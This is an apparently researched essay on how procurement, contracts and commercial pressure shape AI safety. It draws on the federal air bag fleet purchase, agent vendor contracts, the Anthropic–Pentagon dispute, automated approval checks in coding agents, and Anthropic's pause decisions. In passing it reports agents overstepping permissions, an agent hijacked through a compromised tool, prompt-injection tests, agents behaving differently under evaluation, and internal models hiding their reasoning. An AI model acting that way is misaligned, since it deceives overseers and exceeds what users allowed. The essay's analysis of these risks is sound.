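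Some insurers bought early anyway. Nader reports in *Auto Safety Shouldn’t Be a Forgotten Loophole on the Books* that Travelers bought 1,450 of the Tempos and Aetna 600, while Allstate, State Farm and USAA together ordered several hundred. Insurers had more to gain than an ordinary fleet buyer such as a delivery company, which would only protect its own drivers. If air bags became common, insurers would pay fewer injury claims on their customers' cars.

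### What the government learned from its fleet

By the end of March 1989, the federal Tempos had covered about 250 million miles. NHTSA had also fitted air bags to 539 state police cars, which had covered about 65 million miles. Roberts reports that air bags inflated in 167 crashes. In those crashes, 148 drivers had minor injuries or none, 14 had moderate or serious injuries, and no driver had anything worse. One Tempo driver died in a collision with a truck at a closing speed of about 95 miles an hour, which destroyed the car's electrical system before the air bag could inflate.

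These figures can't show how many injuries the air bags prevented, because they include no comparison with similar crashes in cars without air bags. GAO had warned in 1984 that the project was too small to measure this. The figures are more useful for judging reliability. An air bag went off without a crash only twice, both times in an empty parked car, and Roberts knew of no case in which one failed to inflate when it should have.

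The purchase gave every carmaker, including those that hadn't bid, some evidence about the risks of air bags. That evidence was valuable because carmakers worried about lawsuits over air bags that inflated by accident, failed to inflate or injured someone, according to *Automaker Response to Passive Restraint Regulation* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004). In *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* (1985), Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, promised that NHTSA investigators would analyse any accident involving the cars.

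### How much of the spread was due to the purchase

Ford later offered the system to commercial fleets. Chrysler's chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had attacked air bags in a bestselling book in 1984, but in 1988 the company made driver air bags standard on six car lines (Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988)). Nader traces this competition to GSA's order.

A federal rule is the main rival explanation. In July 1984, about three months before Ford was due to start delivering the cars, Dole required manufacturers to fit restraints that worked without the occupant doing anything. The rule applied to 10% of cars in the 1987 model year, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all of them in 1990. Manufacturers could choose air bags or automatic seat belts, which were cheaper. To encourage air bags, Dole let each car with an air bag count as one and a half cars, so a manufacturer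 could meet the 10% requirement by putting air bags in 6.7% of its cars.

The three big American manufacturers sold a little over 400,000 cars with air bags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990, the year the rule first applied to every new car. That timing is strong evidence that the rule mattered. But under the same rule, Japanese manufacturers put air bags in only 6% of the 1990 cars they sold in the United States, compared with a third for American manufacturers. The rule explains why manufacturers acted by 1990, but not why so many chose air bags, the more expensive option.

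Abeles and colleagues think that regulation forced much of the change but that demand also mattered. In surveys from the 1980s, fewer than 10% of buyers ranked safety as the most important feature of a car, and by the late 1990s about a third did. Japanese manufacturers soon followed the Americans, with air bags in 54% of their 1992 cars. A 1991 law made air bags compulsory, but it didn't apply to all new cars until the 1998 model year.

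Government agencies and insurers bought fewer than 10,000 of the Tempos, far below the two million of 1990. Their orders probably brought Ford into the market a few years early and made it harder for other manufacturers to call air bags impractical. Without a deadline for the whole industry, though, Ford's rivals could have waited much longer. It also helped that an air bag protects the buyer's own driver. Fewer buyers might have followed GSA if it had asked for a device that protected only pedestrians.

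### What a buyer can ask an agent vendor for

The retailer with the refund agent is in a weaker position than GSA, but before it signs, it can still send the vendor a security questionnaire about how the vendor protects data and who has access to it. It can also ask for a certificate such as AIUC-1. The contract can then add several kinds of protection.

| Contract term | What it does | How it may fall short |
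|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Lets the retailer inspect the vendor's records or systems | A small retailer may not be able to afford an inspection |
| Incident notice | Makes the vendor report failures by a deadline | It may apply to stolen data but not to wrong decisions |
| Warranty | Promises something about the product, such as an error rate below 1% | It is worth little if nobody measures the error rate |
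| Indemnity | Makes the vendor pay certain claims by outsiders | It may apply to copyright claims but not to refunds wrongly refused |
| Liability cap | Limits how much the retailer can recover from the vendor | It may also limit the warranty and the indemnity |

A liability cap can undo much of the contract's other protection. Suppose the retailer pays the vendor $60,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, as is common. Without human review, the agent in the earlier example makes about 100 errors a month at $400 each, or $40,000 a month. Even if the vendor had promised to pay for every error, it would reach the cap in six weeks. For the rest of the year, errors would cost the vendor nothing unless the retailer cancelled. If the agent caused a data leak with $5 million in losses, the vendor would pay 1.2% of them.

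Raising the cap on the vendor's liability wouldn't necessarily make the agent safer, since the vendor may just charge more, as the provider does in Tsoy's model. The cap matters more when only the vendor can find and fix a fault. Even then, a startup that promises unlimited compensation but has $2 million in the bank can pay at most $2 million.

### The company in the middle

Companies usually keep their contracts confidential, so it's hard to know how often buyers negotiate better terms. Government contract terms are public, and a recent attempt to write them for AI shows that the company that pays for a failure may not be the one that could have prevented it.

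In March 2026 GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft clause for its AI contracts that made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that its model provider complied with every part of the clause, even though it had accepted the provider's terms by clicking a button and couldn't negotiate them.

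If the provider then broke a rule, the small company would have to answer to the government and might recover little or nothing from the provider. The vendor of a refund agent could be in the same position. The retailer may negotiate a generous indemnity from the vendor and feel well protected, even though the model provider, which has far more money and knows the most about the model, has promised the vendor almost nothing.

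GSA published a softer version of the clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new version caps what a contractor could owe for decommissioning a system, and gives the contractor written notice and a chance to fix a violation before GSA can terminate the contract for cause. These changes make the clause easier for small vendors to accept, and some are probably fair, but they also reduce what a vendor stands to lose by breaking the rules. The clause was still a proposal on August 3, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, responded to it in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

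### Checks on data and checks on behaviour

GSA also changed the clause's title from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The new title fairly reflects the clause's current emphasis on data. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the clause would impose requirements for data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development.

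Data protection is easier to write into a contract than good behaviour by an agent. A buyer can ask whether the vendor encrypts customer records, where it stores them and whether it trains models on them, and the vendor can answer each question definitely. The vendor cannot be as definite about whether an agent will respect its limits when the order system is down and a customer is insisting on a refund.

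Security questionnaires have the same weakness, since companies developed them largely for software that stores or processes data. A vendor can have strong passwords and encryption and still sell an agent that gives customers refunds they aren't owed if they ask repeatedly. Some newer questionnaires include questions about AI.

The retailer could write a test of the agent's behaviour into the contract, such as processing 1,000 sample claims with no more than 15 errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would fail about 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time. This is a reasonably good check on ordinary errors. The vendor would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, and neither side should let the agent's developers see the sample claims beforehand.

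A test of this kind provides very little evidence about rare disasters or deliberate attacks. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It warns that an agent's security is nearly impossible to validate reliably, because minor changes in wording can alter the results of current security evaluations and the evaluations only partly capture real conditions. An agent may also behave differently when it is being evaluated.

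The agencies recommend limiting what an agent can do if it goes wrong. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and to extend an agent's autonomy in stages. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need approval. They prioritise containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes over efficiency.

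One of their scenarios is about purchasing. A company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, when it starts work. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent had permission to do both. A questionnaire about the vendor's encryption wouldn't have revealed the problem, but a requirement to check permissions before each payment might have prevented the loss.

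Much of this advice is mainly for developers and vendors, although the agencies suggest that buyers consult it when choosing an agent. A buyer could turn many of the recommendations into contract terms, such as requiring a log that the agent can't alter or a way to restore an earlier version, and check them without predicting the agent's behaviour. But the advice isn't binding, and buyers who want quick savings will be tempted to ignore the most restrictive parts. Taken literally, the advice on sensitive information would rule out most refund agents, since they handle customers' personal details.

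### What governments require when they buy AI

American agencies' purchasing rules are binding but reflect different priorities. According to a Department of Energy acquisition letter (2026), the White House budget office replaced the previous administration's AI purchasing rules in April 2025 with two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. A third followed in December.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires federal contracts for large language models to address two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Russell Vought directs the budget office. At a minimum, agencies have to ask a vendor for four things:

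- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often includes known risks and test results;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, the vendor's instructions to the model and the kinds of output its safety filters block. It should write the requirements into the contract so that it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, which gives this rule more force than most guidance on AI.

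These requirements concern behaviour, but mainly what a model says. An agent could describe a refund policy truthfully and neutrally and then pay the wrong customer. An agency could not learn from anything on the minimum list how often an agent exceeds its permissions. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

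Vought acknowledges that agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of other software, and that what they can learn about a model then depends on whether its developer is willing to cooperate. He also suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features during a contract. Such disclosures are especially useful for agents, because an update can give an agent new powers after the buyer has finished its checks.

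The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, come closer to specifying how a system should work. They draw on the EU's AI Act and include terms on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. There is a fuller version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary, and they leave liability to the rest of the contract. A public body could therefore adopt all of them and still accept a cap on the supplier's liability that leaves it to bear nearly all of a loss.

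### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

Governments don't always use their buying power to add safeguards. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also built safeguards against these uses into the models.

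In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The government did much more than cancel an order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes February 27 posts in which President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

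In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic accepted that the military, not a company, should make operational decisions. Its two exceptions, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, concerned broad types of use rather than particular operations. Anthropic had argued earlier that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost while the department switched to another provider.

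The department wanted the limits removed, although it said it had no plans for either prohibited use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote in a post quoted by the broadcaster DW that the military "has no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was mainly about whether the military or its supplier should decide which lawful uses are acceptable.

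The military has a serious case. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the institute's brief supporting the government. The brief argues that a vendor able to withhold or change a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander wouldn't want to learn during a battle that the software won't carry out an order. But if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong people, most of the harm would fall on neither the buyer nor the vendor, so here too the buyer has too little reason to be careful.

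Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin considered the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk unlawful retaliation, in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. She objected to the government punishing Anthropic outside the contract the two were negotiating.

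In a separate case under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the department's exclusion of Claude. It found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use presented a security risk. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, but the court had not decided on the request by November 20.

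Unlike the Defense Department, a retailer buys to earn a return and can't label a vendor a threat to national security because it dislikes the vendor's limits. But it can switch to another vendor, as the department did. According to Amodei's statement, the department announced a deal with OpenAI on the same day as the posts against Anthropic. A vendor that insists on limits may lose the customer without preventing the use, if a competitor will accept different terms.

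GSA's March draft would have taken a similar approach in civilian contracts. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The law firm Jenner & Block reports that the June version dropped both provisions and limited the licence to the purposes in each contract. The change matters for agents because refusing a suspicious instruction is one way an agent can avoid causing harm.

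### When a requirement changes the product

Requirements are most useful when someone can check them. NHTSA could compare air bag test results with federal standards before GSA took delivery of the cars. If the retailer asks for a "safe" refund agent, it and the vendor may spend years arguing over what "safe" means. The retailer would do better to ask for software that blocks any refund above $100, and then test it by trying to make the agent issue one for $101.

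The buyer also has to be large enough to justify the vendor's effort. Suppose it would cost the vendor $500,000 to build a reliable way to undo an agent's actions. The vendor won't do that for a retailer that pays $60,000 a year, but it might for a bank that pays $3 million. Twenty such retailers might also succeed if they asked together, since they would pay $1.2 million a year in total. Once the feature exists, the vendor can offer it to other customers at little extra cost, much as Ford offered its air bags to other fleets. But large buyers can use the same leverage to weaken safeguards, as Southwest may have done in its contract with Boeing.

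A requirement is easier to sustain if competitors face it too. If only one retailer has a clerk review each refund, it pays $20,000 a month that its rivals save. If every retailer has to do so, none of them gains an advantage by stopping. The 1984 rule put carmakers in that position. GSA's order could not, because GM could decline to bid for the 5,000 government cars. To avoid the rule's 1990 deadline, GM would have had to leave the car market.

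Even a requirement that meets all three conditions will mostly protect whoever wrote it. The retailer will ask for a log of refunds that the agent shouldn't have paid, but it has much less reason to ask for a log of valid claims that the agent rejected. A city that buys an agent to process welfare applications might ask for logs of both kinds of error, because it is supposed to serve the people the agent turns away.

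## How AI vendors respond to commercial pressure

Few buyers write their own safety requirements. Most accept an agent's default settings, so a vendor's change to a default can affect more companies than any single contract. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both redesigned their coding agents to stop for human approval much less often.

### Fewer approvals in coding agents

At the end of 2025, some vendors still relied heavily on approval prompts. Staufer and colleagues found that developer tools such as Claude Code asked users to confirm file edits and commands, while several browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments.

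In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a new mode for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and it used to wait for the user's permission before doing anything outside it. In Auto-review, a second AI agent decides whether to allow those actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. It denied seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases. A person therefore had to decide on three actions instead of 720.

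Anthropic's version, called auto mode, works similarly. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that flags anything suspicious and a slower check that reviews what the filter flagged. The checker sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individuals and small teams.

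Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the old permission prompts were making people careless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues also mention lost productivity, since a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for approval.

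The companies published tests of the automated checks, with these results:

| Test | Who or what checked | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 commands shown to paid testers | The testers | 13.6% |
| The same commands | Auto mode | 89% |
| 52 real cases of Claude overstepping at Anthropic | Auto mode at launch | 83% |
| Synthetic cases of Codex overstepping | Auto-review | 90.3% |

The testers' result probably makes human review look worse than it is, because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they did catch fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early on to 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 83% figure comes from so few cases that the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends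 human review of risky changes to live systems.

Whether the change reduces total harm also depends on how much more work people give their agents. The testers let through about 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so agents using auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before the same number got through. A careful reviewer who catches 80% lets through only 20%, so compared with that reviewer, the allowable increase is less than double. A company that used to review carefully and now runs agents all night could easily exceed that.

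Buyers' demand for auto mode is well documented. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted it because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for research agents that work overnight. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests in the morning. Anthropic says that business users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. Longer runs also use more computing, which both vendors sell, but neither gives this as a reason.

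Competition seems to have had some good effects too. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test Claude models in auto mode and OpenAI's model with Auto-review against instructions hidden in web pages and files. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's model. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, so the gap may have changed. Still, a vendor that advertises such a comparison must expect some buyers to care about it.

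### Tighter limits for large companies

Anthropic moved more slowly with its largest customers. When it turned auto mode on by default for individuals and small teams, it left it off for companies on its Enterprise plan to give their administrators time to review the change. In October, Anthropic still said it would email administrators before turning it on. Administrators can also disable auto mode or specify actions that the agent may never take.

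Staufer and colleagues found that business agents generally had a narrower range of actions than other agents. The software company HubSpot, for instance, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an action, and its agents work mostly inside the customer's own databases. The wish for predictable behaviour is a likely reason, but Staufer and colleagues documented the designs without asking why vendors chose them. Customers can get around the limits fairly easily. A HubSpot customer can set an agent to start automatically when a record changes, and it may then run in the background without approval.

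### Payment for each closed case

Some vendors of customer service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. This pricing suits buyers worried about their return on investment, because they pay nothing when the agent fails to resolve a case. It also gives the vendor a reason to make the agent more capable, and sometimes a reason to make it less cautious.

Suppose the retailer's vendor earns $1 for each refund claim the agent closes and nothing for one it passes to a clerk. For simplicity, suppose also that clerks make no errors. In a month with 10,000 claims, the agent is unsure about 1,000 and would get 10% of those wrong. If it closes all 1,000, the vendor earns an extra $1,000, and the 100 errors cause $40,000 in losses at $400 each. If it passes them on, the clerks' time costs $2,000. Passing them on therefore saves $38,000 across all parties, but the vendor earns $1,000 less.

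A vendor that collects a fee for each claim its AI agent closes earns more if the agent closes claims with less certainty. Because the vendor sets how sure the agent must be, the fee can make the agent less cautious even if the agent doesn't know about it.

A contract can make errors cost the vendor something. Let w be the chance that the agent gets a claim wrong, d the share of errors that someone discovers, and F what the vendor pays for each discovered error, including any returned fee. Closing the claim then earns the vendor, on average,

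1 − w × d × F

dollars. Passing it on earns nothing, so the vendor gains by closing any claim for which this is above zero. The table applies the formula to a claim with a 10% chance of error.

| What the vendor pays for a discovered error | Errors discovered | Average earnings from closing | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any share | $1.00 | Close |
| Returns the $1 fee | All | $0.90 | Close |
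| $20 | All | −$1.00 | Pass on |
| $20 | One in five | $0.60 | Close |
| $400 | One in five | −$7.00 | Pass on |

Refunding the fee for wrong decisions never makes it more profitable for the vendor to pass a claim on than to let its agent decide, because the vendor earns nothing from a claim it passes on and, at worst, nothing from one the agent decides. A penalty for errors can make passing a claim on more profitable, but it has to be large if most errors stay hidden. Errors can stay hidden because a customer who is overpaid has no reason to complain, and one who is wrongly refused may give up. If the contract counts a case as resolved when the customer doesn't respond, the vendor gets its fee for both.

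The retailer could look for errors itself. A clerk who checks a random 5% of 10,000 closed claims costs $1,000 a month and should find about 5% of the errors. Each error found would then have to cost the vendor more than $200 to deter it from closing the doubtful claims. A liability cap could weaken this deterrent. If the cap were a year's fees, at $1 a claim it would be at most $120,000, enough to cover 300 errors at $400 each. A vendor that had to pay for every error would reach the cap after three months of closing doubtful claims.

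Alternatively, the retailer could pay for handovers. If the vendor gets 95 cents for passing a claim to a clerk and refunds its $1 fee for every error, it earns more by passing on any claim with more than a 5% chance of error, assuming all errors are discovered. But then the retailer pays both the vendor and the clerk for each claim passed on, and the vendor gains little by making the agent better at difficult claims.

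These incentives don't matter much when errors cost little. If a mistake costs $10, a claim with a 10% chance of error has an expected loss of $1, which is less than the $2 it would cost to have a clerk check it. Paying per closed case is riskier for large refunds, or for claims where customers bear most of the loss.

The price of a safeguard can also affect whether customers use it. Anthropic used to charge Claude Code users for the computing used by auto mode's checks. In August it stopped charging subscribers for the checks, which removed one reason to turn them off, and it planned to do the same for customers who buy through cloud platforms.

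### What vendors publish about safety tests

A buyer can set sensible penalties only if it has some idea how often an agent fails, and most vendors publish very little about this. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products at the end of 2025 and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them. They found no information about outside testing for 23, and documented third-party tests for only three.

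Only four products had a system card (a report on safety tests) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it can show whether the model refuses to write a fraudulent email, but not whether a refund agent built on it will pay the same claim twice when the order system is slow.

Vendors were more forthcoming about data security. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards, such as the SOC 2 security audit, for all but five products. HubSpot listed several certifications and named the firm that tested its systems by trying to break into them, but published neither the firm's methods nor its results. This roughly fits the idea that vendors publish what buyers ask for in security questionnaires, though the index can't show that the questionnaires are the cause.

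Large AI companies published the most detailed safety reports, probably not because buyers demanded them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report on tests for catastrophic risks and misuse, which a retailer choosing a refund agent is unlikely to ask about. The companies' own safety policies and pressure from outside researchers and governments are more plausible reasons.

Missing information doesn't prove that a vendor skipped the tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and companies' corrections, and just four companies sent substantive comments. Large customers may see unpublished results under confidentiality agreements. The reports on Auto-review and auto mode appeared after the index's cutoff, and both give the share of dangerous actions that the checks missed. Vendors had a commercial reason to publish those figures, because customers needed reassurance before they stopped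 approving actions themselves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A vendor can also decide not to train or release a model. In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", and that its safety work made this harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei also spoke of trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. In these remarks, Amodei didn't name any safeguard that Anthropic had given up because of the pressure.

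That same month, Anthropic weakened the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause whenever a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical article, the version that took effect on February 24 requires a pause only if Anthropic's leaders judge that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

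This argument concerns rivals rather than customers. The new policy took effect the day Amodei met the defence secretary about military use of Claude, but the stated reason is unrelated to that dispute. The argument has some force, since a pause by the second-place company would not stop the leader. But if three companies are within weeks of each other, each can reasonably deny being ahead, so none pauses. The earlier promise avoided this problem because it applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead.

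Amodei defended Anthropic's approach in a November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that its strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and to use "market-like forces" to spread them. In his main example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He added that customers sometimes have a similar effect and that Anthropic had often given up revenue for its mission.

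Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real and that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also thinks Anthropic makes its rivals race faster by racing itself, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". If he's right, customers who push other vendors to copy Anthropic help only a little.

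### Models that staff think are too risky to release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the ones the companies sell, and both companies have struggled to control them in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or invented a harmless-looking account of it. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

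Mills's interviews with more than two dozen people show a serious dispute, but they don't show how many employees are on each side. Some of those who know the models best told her they feared their executives would choose profits over safety. So far, the companies have held these models back.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI had already stopped training once that year, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

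Six days after Mills's report, Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. It paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

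StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and he mentions neither customers nor investors among his reasons. Anthropic would want the first part of the plan, protecting the model from theft, for its own sake.

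The delay was somewhat surprising. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, that the company would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic was evidently still willing to delay on its own after dropping its promise to pause. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary delay than on a promise, because the company chooses when the delay ends.

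The prospectus also describes a strong commercial reason to keep going. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Amodei wants a legal speed limit to prevent the full version, in which no human guides the process. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees the 14-day wait as a small first step towards such a limit. The business plan and the speed limit are compatible if the law binds every serious rival, but until it does, Anthropic has a business reason to keep its own limits modest.

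### Whether current sales make waiting easier

Anthropic can afford a short delay to a new model because its existing models stay on sale. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. It also had $131 billion on hand. In June, PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, estimated that businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that existing customers' spending was growing by at least 40% a year. At that rate, existing customers who together pay $1 million this year would pay at least $1.4 million next year, without Anthropic having to find new ones.

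A long delay would be much harder. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz considered even that disappointing. At that rate, delaying all growth by six weeks would leave revenue about 16% lower at any later date, or roughly $2.6 billion lower in a quarter like the last one. The real cost may be smaller, because current models can still win new customers, or larger if some buyers leave for good.

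Anthropic has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can't pay for that without much more growth. Revenue from current customers pays for a pause, but the plans Anthropic has based on that revenue make a pause more expensive.

Those customers may not wait, either. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 products let users choose between models from different providers, so a buyer may be able to switch models without replacing its agent. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to stronger competition from OpenAI. Daniela Amodei acknowledged that some customers also wanted a model Anthropic was holding back. Buyers' doubts about their own return on AI could reduce the pressure to release models quickly. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash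 before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which 40% of companies reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Companies disappointed with their current models may be less eager for the next one, but they will also spend less, which leaves Anthropic with less money to sustain it through a delay.

Safety helps Anthropic's sales in some ways. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, says the company's reputation for caution has reassured corporate buyers. But refusing a customer can put others off. Anthropic's prospectus warns that its dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

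Public shareholders are a newer source of pressure. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. Shareholders can't easily outvote Anthropic's founders, who together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake can also elect most of the board, and the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. These arrangements let Anthropic's leaders delay releases but don't require them to. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the shares began trading, so it's too early to tell how shareholders would react to a longer one.

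Of the measures Anthropic announced, holding back a finished model means giving up sales it could make now, while postponing training affects a product that doesn't exist yet. Mills describes how AI companies could recover some of those sales by keeping their strongest models internal and selling specialised products that use them. A retailer, for example, might pay the vendor to process its refunds without having direct access to the model. The vendor would then set the agent's permissions and decide which claims a person sees, and the retailer could insist on caution only through the contract.
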